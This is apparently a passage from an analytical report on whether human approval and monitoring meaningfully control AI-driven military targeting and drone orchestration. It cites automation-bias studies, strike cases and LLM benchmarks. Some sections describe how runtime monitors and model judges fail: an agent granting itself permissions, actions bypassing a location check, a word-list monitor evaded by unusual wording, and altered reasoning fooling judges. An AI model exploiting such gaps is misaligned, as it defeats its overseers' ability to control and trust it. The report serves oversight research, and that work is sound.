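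A person's approval affects the outcome only if that person would have rejected a wrong target. Nobody can observe this in a single case, because a truck holds either soldiers or villagers and the commander answers once. But an army can check whether the conditions for a real decision were present and, over many cases, check the results.

### Four conditions for a real approval

| Condition | What an inspector could check | How it could fail at the river |
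|---|---|---|
| Information independent of the machine's recommendation | Whether the person saw evidence that the software had not already interpreted | The label and the confidence score both come from the program that picked the truck |
| Time to use it | How many seconds were left once the evidence was on the screen | The thermal camera arrives as the truck enters the wood |
| Authority to refuse without penalty | What happened to people who refused | The brigade demands reasons for every refusal and none for an approval |
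| Refusals that follow the machine's errors | Whether people refuse wrong recommendations far more often than right ones | The commander refuses one truck in twenty, whoever is inside |

Refusals are the best evidence of whether approval is a real decision because they show what people did with the information and time they had. A low refusal rate proves little by itself, because if the software is wrong about one truck in a thousand, a careful commander will approve nearly everything.

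Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, reviews research on people who work with drone swarms, mainly in disaster response, and concludes that having a human in the loop is not enough. Citing earlier work by Sterz and colleagues, Longo says that effective oversight requires the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. The table leaves out self-control and intentions because an inspector can hardly check them. They still matter, because a commander who is frightened or wants revenge may approve an attack despite having clear information against it.

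Longo also warns that a display full of scores and reasons can satisfy a rule requiring explanations without giving the operator a way to check or correct the machine's classification. The operator should also be able to challenge the inputs, for example by pointing out that a sensor has become unreliable. Longo's report is a narrative review, so it sets out the case for these conditions but doesn't measure how much each one contributes.

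An article in The Cove describes what approval may be like for an Australian commander. At 02:47, an ally's software recommends a strike with a confidence score of 0.94, and the commander has 90 seconds to authorise it. The legal officer gets 30 of those seconds. If the score is accurate, about six in every hundred such targets are wrong, and the commander can't tell from the score which ones they are.

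The article proposes that the legal officer use evidence independent of the AI to check whether the target is lawful, and that a second person approve the riskier strikes. The second person adds little if both look at the same label. The article also reminds officers that they can say no. This is hard in practice, because an officer who refuses may have to explain why a real enemy got away.

### Experiments on automation bias

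People often fail to refuse even when nobody would punish them for refusing. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some participants got advice from a human analyst and others from an AI system, then could keep or change their answers. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew the most. A short course on the orchestrator could therefore leave a commander more inclined to accept its mistakes than no course would.

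Holbrook and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill*, had people sort briefly shown images into enemies and civilians before deciding on simulated drone strikes. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, so its advice was worthless. When it disagreed, most people changed their minds, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50, no better than guessing.

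It also matters when the commander sees the software's advice. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo et al., 2024), participants judged defendants in invented criminal cases. Wrong advice from a supposed AI system harmed their judgments more when they saw it before forming their own view. At the river, the display could hide the software's label until the commander had recorded an opinion of the picture. This would take a few more seconds and would protect the commander's judgment of the trucks on the screen, but it would not help with the trucks that the orchestrator had left out.

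None of these participants were soldiers on duty. Military training might make people more sceptical of a machine, or quicker to follow a recommendation that looks like an order.

### The Air Force's planning experiments

The US Air Force has tested serving personnel alongside AI in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Participants write courses of action, which are plans for problems such as deciding which aircraft should strike which targets. In the first experiment, in 2025, planning with AI was seven times as fast and produced no more errors than people made without it.

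In the second, people took about 16 minutes to write three plans, while the software wrote ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). That is about 400 times as many plans per minute. Major General Robert Claude said that some of the software's plans would not have worked because of subtle errors, such as failing to allow for which sensor suits the weather. The software teams had only two weeks to build their tools, and Claude expected better tools to make fewer errors.

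In the official account, Henley (2025) emphasises that the machines generated 30 times more options than teams of people, but someone still has to find the bad ones. If an officer needs one minute to check each of the ten plans, the speed gain per plan falls from 400 times to about five. The officer can keep the full gain only by approving plans without checking them.

In the third experiment, the best tool had a 97 per cent success rate, about double that of the people taking part. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) gives several reasons for caution. The organisers deliberately put people under stress and gave them unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, which the people partly forgot. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up all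 the data and reworked the text beforehand, and Colonel John Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. But stress and unfamiliar problems are common in war, so the comparison isn't as unfair as it may look.

A success rate of 97 per cent also makes the remaining errors harder to catch. At that rate, there is a 40 per cent chance that the next 30 plans will all be good, and after 30 good plans an officer has little reason to expect a bad one. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who began as a sceptic, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and told Henley that this had increased Nguyen's trust in the system. Such trust is sensible when an officer has time to supply the missing 20 per cent, but it would be dangerous with 90 seconds left.

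In May 2026 the Air Force linked three kinds of AI tool in one chain. The first identified what the sensors had found, the second matched weapons and other resources to it, and the third wrote the plans. An orchestrator built by the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them. Captain Adam Sochia said that a team that used to need 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking could now complete five or six, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026). If the total time stayed the same, each tasking got about ten minutes of human attention.

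Errors can also accumulate along such a chain. If each tool were right 97 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right only 91 per cent of the time. The early trends Ohlund described were about speed, and the Air Force was still analysing the data at the time. *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* (U.S. Space Force, 2026), which announces a later experiment, also emphasises speed.

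Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, whose squadron helps run the experiments, told SIGNAL Media that a human will always be the final decision-maker. He added that many decisions are available and that they come "faster and faster". The published results don't show how often participants rejected a bad plan, which would be the best measure of the value of that final decision.

### Patriot batteries in 2003

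Approval under time pressure failed long before language models existed. Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew.

The British Ministry of Defence published its inquiry's findings in 2004. The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the equipment that should have identified the jet as friendly was not working. The battery's crew had about one minute to decide. They had trained to recognise generic threats but not to spot false alarms, and they lacked the link to their headquarters that could have given them a wider picture. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the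 jet as its course changed.

The Patriot crew could have refused to fire, but they believed a missile was coming for them, so refusing seemed dangerous even if no superior would punish them for it. Ten days later, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot system's operation was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software.

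The board also noted that real targets were rare. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots faced nine ballistic missile attacks. If every flight had passed within view of a battery and the software had misread one in 10,000, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones. Nearly a third of the alarms would have been false, even though the software correctly identified 99.99 per cent of friendly aircraft. This is the same problem as in the example of the quiet night at the river. A crew who knew only that the software was very accurate would badly underestimate the chance that an alarm was false.

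### Twelve thousand detections a week

Ukraine's Avengers software analyses video from drones and cameras and feeds its detections into Delta. *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, says the software can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, but gives no source for the figure. People then confirm the targets and decide which are worth a munition. The article asks whether exhausted analysts can still do this properly or only approve the results without checking them.

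Twelve thousand detections a week is about 71 an hour, day and night, or one every 50 seconds. How much attention each detection can get depends on how many people share the work and what they do with it.

| Time spent on each detection | Work arriving each hour | People needed on duty, with no breaks |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds, a glance at the picture | 24 minutes | 1 |
| 5 minutes, a comparison with another source | 6 hours | 6 |
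| 15 minutes, a search for civilians nearby | 18 hours | 18 |

Ukraine has many analysts along a very long front, so 12,000 detections don't by themselves show that approval has become a formality. Some detections will also be repeats of the same vehicle, and many will never lead to a request to attack. The figure does show how little staff time a glance takes. Any brigade can spare 20 seconds for each detection, but independently checking all of them would take six people on duty at all hours, or 18 over three shifts, not counting breaks.

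The Cipher Brief suggests capping how many urgent alerts one person receives, and treating approval rates near 100 per cent under heavy load as a warning. It also argues for removing human approval in some cases. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor is designed to destroy incoming drones without a person approving each shot, because waiting for approval during a mass attack could lead to more deaths than it prevents. If a person can't add anything in the time available, it would be more honest to acknowledge that and have people decide where and when the interceptors may fly.

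### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. Kevin Baker traced this strike to an outdated database. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 dead, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts are higher.

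The Pentagon had not published its own inquiry by 23 October. Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration had not directly accepted blame, although the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck. According to Just Security, several news outlets have reported a preliminary military finding that American forces were probably responsible and that the error came from outdated target coding at the Defense Intelligence Agency. An official quoted by Egypt Independent said the failures went back years and involved several layers.

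There is less agreement about AI's role. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials have said the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. That establishes Maven's role in the campaign but not in this strike.

Unnamed people involved in the internal review made the more specific allegations to Bloomberg. As EconoTimes summarises their account, military records still labelled the school site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven included it in its recommendations for the first day. They said some staff at US Central Command put too much confidence in such recommendations. Civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered the attack. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that,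 in his own assessment, a person had made the final decision.

Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites other unnamed sources who blame people. Public information showed that there was a school at the site, and satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. But reviewers who used the old record and did not compare new images with old ones would have had little reason to doubt the record. The Decoder, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports that the military also missed a note saying the site was a school.

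These accounts can all be true. People could have left a wrong label in a database, Maven could have passed it on, and reviewers could have approved the target by consulting the same record that had produced it. The review would then not have been an independent check, however many people took part. Time pressure explains less here than it does at the river, because a school doesn't move and the record had been out of date for about ten years. Maven reportedly cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and staff could have used the time saved to compare satellite images. It is still unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison.

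Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). This could help if the checking software uses other sources, because a second program that read the old database would only have confirmed the mistake. The Decoder mentions one proposal, an automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps that would flag conflicts for a person to examine.

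In September, the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told a congressional human rights commission hearing on military AI that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). She said that people who make the final decision often lack the information, time or ability to challenge the machine, and cited Ukraine, where AI has cut some decisions from hours to minutes. Her expert testimony concerns a general danger and does not establish what happened at Minab.

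### Mistakes without AI

People have made similar mistakes by themselves. In May 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency. CIA director George Tenet told Congress that officers had located the arms agency by a flawed method, and that the databases meant to catch such errors did not have the embassy's current address. None of the several people who checked the target used an accurate source.

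People can also misjudge a situation that a machine has recorded correctly. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computers had recorded the aircraft climbing, but crew members, who thought they were under attack, reported that it was descending towards them. The passengers might have lived if the crew had relied more on the computers.

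A person's approval can make results better or worse, depending on whether the person or the software is more accurate. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data in which Maven correctly identified about 60 per cent of objects, and fewer than 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather, while human analysts identified 84 per cent. Bloomberg published those figures in 2024, so they are a poor guide to current software. If the software becomes more accurate than the analysts, a person who overrules it at random will mostly turn right answers into wrong ones.

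The strongest argument for faster analysis is that it can free up time for hard cases. A team that once spent an hour on each tasking could let the software draft the plan in ten minutes and spend the other 50 checking for villagers. Sochia's team spent the hour on more taskings instead, which was the purpose of that experiment. In war, a commander will usually have more targets waiting, so the saved time will go to checking only if somebody reserves it. The river battalion could reserve it by limiting attacks to one every ten minutes unless its own soldiers were in danger.

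### Data that could settle the dispute

Armies could assess how much judgment goes into their approvals by recording refusals, decision times and the evidence each person opened. But refusal rates can mislead if nobody knows which recommendations were wrong. Suppose two officers each receive 200 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong. If one refuses the 20 wrong recommendations and the other refuses 20 correct ones, both have a refusal rate of 10%.

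| | Wrong recommendations refused | Right recommendations refused | Overall refusal rate | Wrong targets among those approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer who checks | 18 of 20 | 2 of 180 | 10% | 2 of 180, or 1% |
| Officer who refuses at random | 2 of 20 | 18 of 180 | 10% | 18 of 180, or 10% |

Suppose the software is wrong in a tenth of its recommendations, and two officers each refuse a tenth of them. If one officer refuses at random, the share of wrong targets among the approved targets is the same as it would be with no person involved.

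To tell them apart, the army has to know the right answers, which it often never learns in war. It can plant errors instead. Airports do this by adding fake weapons to X-ray images of real bags to see whether screeners notice. At the river, testers could insert recorded pictures of farmers' trucks labelled "army truck", and lock the weapons so that a mistaken approval would harm nobody. They would need many planted errors that resemble the ones the software really makes, such as mislabelling trucks in the shade. Even an officer who caught all of 30 planted errors could still be missing nearly one in ten such errors overall, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

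Comparing decision times for clear and doubtful targets would show whether commanders use the evidence. A commander who takes five seconds over a tank and 50 over a canvas-backed truck is probably weighing it. Another might have the same average time but take about 20 seconds over every truck, clear or doubtful, and is probably not weighing much.

Testers should also run the same cases three ways: with people alone, with software alone, and with people approving what the software recommends. If the combination catches no more errors than the software alone, the approval step only adds delay and a person to hold responsible. If it catches more, the army can measure how the benefit shrinks as the time limit drops from ten minutes to 90 seconds to 20 seconds. The Air Force's experiments already have most of the equipment and people these tests need.

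The Pentagon may already hold some of this data for Minab. Logs could show when the school site entered the target list, which images the reviewers opened, and how long they looked. They could also show how many of that day's other recommendations the same reviewers rejected.

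## Whether an automated orchestrator preserves the commander's intent

The logs of a strike can show whether anyone had a real chance to refuse it, but the software interprets the commander's order before that point. Supporters of meaningful human command want commanders to exercise judgment mainly when giving that order, so their proposal depends on the orchestrator doing what the commander meant. A simple test is whether the commander, after seeing the orchestrator's tasks and the reasons for them, would say "yes, that's what I meant". Drones can stay within every written limit and still fail this test, as they did when the thermal camera left the village road.

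### Five ways to lose an order's meaning

The orchestrator could depart from the river commander's spoken order, with its 300-metre rule around the village, in at least five ways.

| How intent is lost | What happens at the river |
|---|---|
| The software mishears the order or picks the wrong meaning | It hears "each bank" instead of "east bank", so drones start following vehicles that never cross. Or it measures the 300 metres from the middle of a village that is 400 metres across, which lets armed drones come within 100 metres of the nearest houses. |
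| A constraint drops out when the software divides the work | The orchestrator gives an armed drone the task "follow the truck" without the rule about the village. The truck drives into the village, and the drone follows it. |
| A sub-goal outlives its purpose | The orchestrator posts a drone over a farm track that trucks could use to reach the ford. Floodwater closes the track at one o'clock, but the drone stays there until its battery runs low. |
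| Old information shapes a new task | The enemy kept fuel in a barn last night and has since left, but the software still has the barn marked as a depot. It labels the farmer's truck as military because the truck came from there. |
| The software fails to ask | An army truck tows a villager's tractor out of the river. A company commander would radio for guidance, but the software counts the tractor as part of a military convoy. |

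The approval gate solves only part of this problem. A commander who saw the tractor on the screen would probably refuse the attack. But the gate would not stop an armed drone from following a truck into the village, because the order requires approval for attacks but not for movement. In the barn example, the commander would see a picture of a dark truck and a note that it came from a fuel depot, which would make the wrong decision look better supported.

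*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026), a design for software that drafts military plans, treats the first reading of the order as the stage that needs the most precision. The software has to identify the intent of commanders up to two levels above, the tasks the order states, and the tasks it only implies. If one of the battalion's patrols is due back across the ford at three, any officer in the battalion would know to leave it a way through, even though the commander's three sentences don't mention the patrol.

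### How small errors add up

Suppose every order goes through five steps. The software transcribes the words, turns them into goals and limits, splits the goals into tasks, assigns the tasks to drones, and revises the plan as reports arrive. If each step preserves the commander's intent 98 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, the whole chain preserves it 0.98⁵ of the time, or about 90 per cent. If a headquarters issued 200 orders a day, about 19 would fail to preserve the commander's intent. For the whole chain to reach 98 per cent, each step would have to reach about 99.6 per cent.

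Most of the 19 would do little harm. For example, a drone might watch the wrong bend in the river for ten minutes. But nobody would know in advance which ones mattered.

The errors are unlikely to be independent. A confusing order may cause errors at several steps, which concentrates the errors in fewer orders. In the extreme case, the same four orders a day go wrong at all five steps and the other 196 have no errors. A later step can also correct an earlier mistake, for example if the program that assigns the tasks has its own copy of the 300-metre rule.

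If the errors instead fell on different orders every time, the total would only rise from 19 to 20. A bigger danger is that the 98 per cent comes from testing each step alone, with clean input. In use, each step works on the previous step's output. If that lowers each step's rate to 95 per cent, the chain preserves intent only 77 per cent of the time, and 45 orders a day go wrong. Richard and colleagues add that an error can look more authoritative each time one agent passes it to another. At the river, "possible fuel store" could become "fuel depot" and then "military site" without any new evidence.

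The daily average also hides nights when many orders are distorted. The wrong label on the barn might affect no orders for a week and then distort every order about that farm within an hour.

### How well language models translate orders

Researchers have measured parts of this chain, nearly always in simulation and mostly on civilian tasks.

A model must at least produce instructions that a robot can run. In *CommandSwarm*, Majeed and Majid (2026) used small language models to turn commands into behaviour trees, which are branching plans built from a fixed list of actions. A separate program, the parser, rejected any tree with a faulty structure or an unlisted action. When their chosen model got no worked examples, the parser rejected all of its trees. Extra training raised the acceptance rate to 72 per cent, and two examples in the prompt raised it to 98. But a tree can pass the parser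 and still be wrong. If the commander says "freeze when you reach the target" and the model writes "form a line", the parser accepts the tree because forming a line is also on the list.

Larger models can plan a whole search from one sentence, such as "I need to check the houses; one of them might be on fire". *UAV-SwarmAgent* (Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues, 2026) tested three recent models, which chose points to inspect on a map. Fixed software then divided the points among up to five simulated drones. The drones found the fire, oil spill or crash in 244 of 255 missions (95.7 per cent). In five of the 11 failures, the model had put no point near the incident, so no drone flew over it. In the other six, a drone flew over the incident but its recognition software missed it.

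This result is encouraging for simple orders, but it is only weak evidence of how the system handles limits or ambiguous wording. The researchers used one fixed sentence for each type of incident, and they counted a mission as a success even if it produced many false alarms. A typical mission sent back 37 pictures. In a typical wildfire mission, only 57 per cent of the pictures showed the fire.

Models have done worse when they had to run the mission as well as plan it. In *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026), Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues gave six models control of ten simulated drones and ran each task ten times. In one task, the drones collected readings from humidity and temperature sensors, and the model had to turn on the irrigation if the averages crossed fixed thresholds. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 collected every reading in 90 per cent of runs but made the right decision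 in only 40 per cent, while GLM 4.7 decided correctly every time. GPT-5.2 tended to irrigate when it shouldn't have, and DeepSeek V3.2 tended not to when it should have.

These models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. The kind of error still matters for the river, because the two models had the right data and a written rule but misapplied the rule. An ordinary program can make that comparison in one line of code and will give the same answer every time.

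The way designers arrange the models also affects the result. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (2026), one task required drones to find three numbers and add them up to choose the right corridor. Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded in 80 per cent of the hardest tasks when arranged as a commander with sub-agents, and in 10 per cent without a commander. Claude Opus 5's success rate on the three-number task fell from 80 per cent to 40 per cent when the researchers switched off its reasoning. Each figure comes from only ten attempts, but the gaps are large. An army that tested one arrangement would know little about how the same model would perform in another.

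*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) is the test closest to staff work. It gave twenty models ten invented crises, each described in ten to twelve documents, and asked for a mission analysis, in which a staff states the problem before anyone proposes a plan. Military planning experts wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for the answers. The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, met 62 per cent of them.

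The models did best on constraints, where they met 72 per cent of the requirements on average. They met 58 per cent of the requirements that one document stated outright and 33 per cent of those they had to infer. About 60 per cent of the failures were omissions. In one case, the documents named seven partner governments and the model wrote "willing regional partners". A busy commander could easily miss the omission, but the staff would need the names to make a plan. Each answer also contained three to five serious mistakes that the experts had listed in advance, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact.

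No human staff wrote answers to the same crises, so the scores don't show that officers would do better. The researchers capped each answer at 3,000 words, and models scored higher without the cap. The river order is much shorter than a dozen documents, so 62 per cent would be too low an estimate for it, but 98 per cent at every step looks optimistic for any order that depends on unstated knowledge.

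### What current tests miss

Richard and colleagues point out that a misread order can look exactly like good initiative. If the orchestrator moves a drone from the ford to the village road, it may have done so because a patrol reported trucks there, which the commander would want. Or it may have taken "the crossing" in its orders to mean the crossroads in the village. The drone flies the same path in both cases, so a tester who checks only where it ends up can't tell them apart. Testers would have to examine the steps that led to the move, which takes far more work.

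A plan can also fail even when each part passes its own test. One agent might schedule battery changes for two o'clock because it predicts little activity then, while another schedules its most intensive search for the same time. The conflict appears only when the orchestrator combines the two plans. Human staffs often catch such conflicts when they talk to one another, and that check is lost if software does the coordinating.

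A few test runs don't establish much, because agents can respond differently to identical orders. Richard and colleagues cite research in which seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents reported effects smaller than the ordinary variation between runs, so someone who tested one of those designs once could not tell an improvement from chance.

They suggest two tests that would suit the river. Testers could plant a known error between two agents, such as a message that omits the 300-metre rule, and check whether any later step detects it. They could also keep a frozen copy of the system as it was when it passed its tests, and give it some of the same reports as the system in use. If the two started to make different plans, the cause would probably be something in the memory of the system in use.

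### Checks before the drones move

Armies already rely on subordinates to repeat orders back. An orchestrator's read-back should show the record that the drones will follow, both on a map and in different words from the commander's. A program that only repeats "300 metres from the village" could still be measuring from the wrong point. A map would show the commander that the zone's edge runs 100 metres from the nearest houses and that there are search areas on both banks. At 20 seconds per read-back, 200 orders a day would take just over an hour.

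A read-back is weaker against omissions, the most common failure in the mission-analysis tests, because people find it harder to notice a missing item than a wrong one. The display could help by listing standard headings and leaving the unanswered ones blank. An empty box marked "own patrols" might remind the commander about the patrol due back at three. Sautenkov and colleagues show the operator the planned inspection points before launch, but they have not yet tested whether operators notice a missing one.

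Simulating the plan before launch can reveal problems while the commander can still correct them. The software could run the plan against a few dozen invented nights, including one in which a truck turns into the village. The simulated armed drone would follow it, and the commander could correct the task. This works only for events that somebody thought to include. If the simulation also had the barn marked as a depot, the mistake about the farmer's truck would look like a success.

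### Fixed limits, monitors and logs

A rules engine like the one in the GURU design could block every command that would take an armed drone into the exclusion zone, even if the task "follow the truck" left that rule out. In an early version of Sautenkov and colleagues' system, the model wrote the code that sent the drones out. One model changed the scale of the coordinates with no warning, which shifted every route. The researchers then moved those calculations into fixed software. But a fixed limit still depends on someone entering the right numbers, and if the zone's centre is wrong, the software will enforce the wrong zone.

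Some violations appear only when several permitted actions are combined. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that plans medical flights. The agent obtains the protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a lawful route across the front line, and then amends the cargo list. The list's main field still reads "cargo", but the notes mention ammunition. Each action is acceptable alone, but together they send ammunition across the line under a medical marking, which is a misuse of a protected emblem.

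The monitor checks an object's location, earlier events and the content of the text together. It tries each action on a copy of the simulated world and allows the real action only if the trial breaks no rule. If it refuses an action, it reports the rule and the evidence that led to the refusal, so that the planner can try something else or a person can review the refusal.

The test used 400 simulated missions and a simple planning program that had no information about the rules on sharing casualty records. The program broke a rule in 77 per cent of missions without the monitor and in none with it. The monitor also reduced the share of missions in which the records were delivered from 100 to 85 per cent. In the other 15 per cent, the program could not reach any permitted destination, so the monitor was right to stop it. In a separate comparison, a guard that examined each action in isolation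 missed two thirds of the attacks and blocked a third of the legitimate missions.

The researchers wrote both the attacks and the rules, so the results might be worse against a real opponent. The part that reads text relies on a list of words, so an agent that described ammunition in unusual terms could get past it. The design is still promising for the river. A monitor could require a new look at any site before a label more than 12 hours old counts as evidence, which would address the problem with the barn.

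An approval gate can catch problems that no written rule covers, such as the tractor. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) combines a gate with several other safeguards in a design for the Brazilian armed forces. A coordinating agent splits each request among specialised agents, each of which can reach only some of the data and tools. In administrative work, the agents can consult and combine non-sensitive data fairly freely, but they can only write reports. In tactical work, they can only issue alerts and suggestions. A person must approve any recommendation that would affect weapons or operational systems.

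The Brazilian design also accepts instructions only from authenticated members of the chain of command. It checks whether each agent is still working towards the authorised objective and alerts a person if one is not. This check could flag the drone over the flooded track if a report of the flood reaches the system. Braga and colleagues have not built a prototype, but they propose judging one partly by how often people overrule it and how long approvals take. The US Air Force's published experiments lack both figures.

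Logs let investigators find the step where an order went wrong, though they don't stop the error as it happens. A useful log would keep the recording of the commander's voice, the record the software made from it, and the reason for each later change. It would also show where each stored fact came from and when, which few systems save, according to Richard and colleagues. Investigators might therefore discover that the barn's label led to the attack without finding out who or what had applied it.

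### When machines check machines

A person could check 200 read-backs a day but not the thousands of smaller changes the orchestrator makes afterwards, so software has to do most of that checking. Researchers already use language models to grade other models' military plans. In *WARBENCH* (2026), three experts in military law wrote checklists, and a language model applied them to the plans.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues compared their own model judge with four trained planners. Its verdicts matched the planners' majority 78 per cent of the time, and by another measure it agreed with individual planners about as well as they agreed with one another. On the most serious type of mistake, agreement fell to 64 per cent. The judge also relied on requirements that experts had written for each crisis, and no such list will exist for an order that the commander gives at short notice.

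An opponent may also be able to fool a model judge. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised the judges' false-positive rates by up to 90 per cent. They conclude that model judges are better for exploring problems and deciding what people should look at first than for certifying a system as safe.

A second machine helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. If a checker catches 90 per cent of the 19 bad orders, about two get through. But if the checker uses the same language model and misreads half of those orders in the same way, it catches 90 per cent of only the other half, and about ten get through. A simple program that measures distances doesn't misread orders the way the language model does, but it checks only what it was programmed to measure.

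The checker can also have faults. After most of their testing, Kekatos and colleagues found three actions that could put a casualty record in a forbidden place without going through the location check. They also found that the agent could grant itself the permission it needed and then use it. At the river, the equivalent would be a monitor that checked "move" commands but not "follow" commands, so that an armed drone could still reach the village by following a truck. The researchers fixed the faults they found but could not claim to have found every one.

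That leaves people with four jobs: to set the limits, sample the logs, investigate failures and switch the system off. Sampling works well for common faults. If 19 of a day's 200 orders go wrong and an officer examines ten at random, the officer has about a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one bad order on the first day. But if a fault affects only one order a day, the officer will take 20 days on average to find it. A sample should therefore include more of the orders that involved weapons, the village or an overruled warning.

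A battalion that has replaced most of its pilots with an orchestrator can't fly 40 drones by hand, so an officer who suspects a fault has to either keep using the system or switch it off and lose the use of almost all the drones. Switching it off is realistic only if the battalion keeps some crews in practice, or if the system can drop back to simpler functions, such as holding position and sending video.

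It is debatable whether these jobs amount to oversight of decisions or only of the system that makes them. Supporters can say that officers have always worked this way. A colonel doesn't check each decision a lieutenant makes, but sets limits, inspects some of the work and removes a lieutenant who keeps making mistakes. The colonel can also ask the lieutenant how they understood an order. An orchestrator can answer that question too, but its answer may not describe how it actually reached its decision.

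When people exercise control matters more than what that control is called. An officer who reads the log the day after an attack can improve later orders but can't help the family in the truck that was hit. A commander who bars armed drones from a village has already made a decision about every truck that drives into it. For decisions that people can reverse, such as where a camera points, checking a sample and correcting mistakes may well be enough. For an attack within the commander's limits, sampling and correction give people control over how often the system makes mistakes, but not over that particular attack.

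### Who owns the orchestrator

Whoever owns the software may decide who can change the limits, read the logs and refuse an update. CSIS argues that the US military should own its orchestration layer, which "cannot sit inside a private company any more than the nuclear arsenal could". Companies would still build it, but the military would not lose it if a chief executive had a change of mind or an ally distrusted one supplier. In March 2026 the Pentagon made the Maven Smart System a formal programme and, in effect, the backbone of its joint command network. CSIS doubts that Maven is ready for the role, because its designers built it for intelligence and targeting rather than for directing thousands of drones.

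Owning the whole system may be impractical. Kekatos and colleagues note that armed forces buy language models as finished components, which suppliers update on their own schedule, so an army can't count on retraining a model that misreads its orders. But it can control the connection between the model and the drones. It could own the limits, the monitors, the logs and the off switch, and get the model from a supplier. It would also need the right to delay an update until the new version had passed the tests the old one passed, since an update could otherwise suddenly change how the drones interpret "stop".

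Government ownership also removes an outside check. A supplier that keeps control of its software can refuse to let an army use it for certain purposes, as Anthropic tried to do with autonomous weapons. CSIS treats such refusals as a risk to the military. People who fear that a government will loosen its own limits may see such refusals as a safeguard, although an unelected company provides it.

A single orchestrator for every service would let an army drone find a target for a navy one, which is one reason CSIS wants it. But Richard and colleagues warn that systems built on one or two underlying models can all fail at once for the same reason. If every battalion used the same model, and it misread a phrase at the river, it would misread that phrase everywhere else that night. Buying from several suppliers would reduce that risk, but the services would then have to make sure that all the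 models interpreted an order the same way.

In a coalition, it is harder to tell whether the commander's intent has been preserved, because one ally's orchestrator may pass tasks to another's that works under different rules of engagement. Richard and colleagues describe a case in which connecting a national system to a shared one changes who exchanges information with whom, even though no national authority decided on the change. If a British commander's order changed meaning on its way through an American orchestrator to an Australian drone, all three countries would need access to the log to find out where the change happened.

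## Who decides when military supply is automated

The battery forecast that moved the thermal camera off the village road also came from software. Nobody had to approve it, because the Pentagon's directive doesn't cover systems that aren't weapons. This hardly matters for most supply decisions, but the software that reorders batteries can also determine which battalion goes without them.

Automated supply works as a cycle. Units report what they have used, and a program forecasts what they will use next. When a unit's stock falls to a set level, the program issues an order. If the depot has the goods, software assigns them to a vehicle. If it doesn't, the program buys more or divides the available stock among units. Somebody records the delivery, and the new figure goes into the next forecast. A person can intervene at any step, but the cycle will run without one as long as reports keep arriving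 and the depot has enough stock.

### When to order more batteries

Logistics staff call the set level the reorder point. Suppose the river battalion uses an average of 30 batteries a day, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much daily use varies) of 10, and a delivery takes four days. The battalion will use about 120 batteries while it waits. If it ordered only when it had 120 left, it would run out before the delivery arrived about half the time, so it also needs a reserve.

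Heavy and quiet days partly cancel out, so the standard deviation grows only with the square root of the number of days. Over four days it is 10 × √4 = 20. If demand follows a bell curve, it stays below the average plus 1.65 standard deviations 95 per cent of the time. So:

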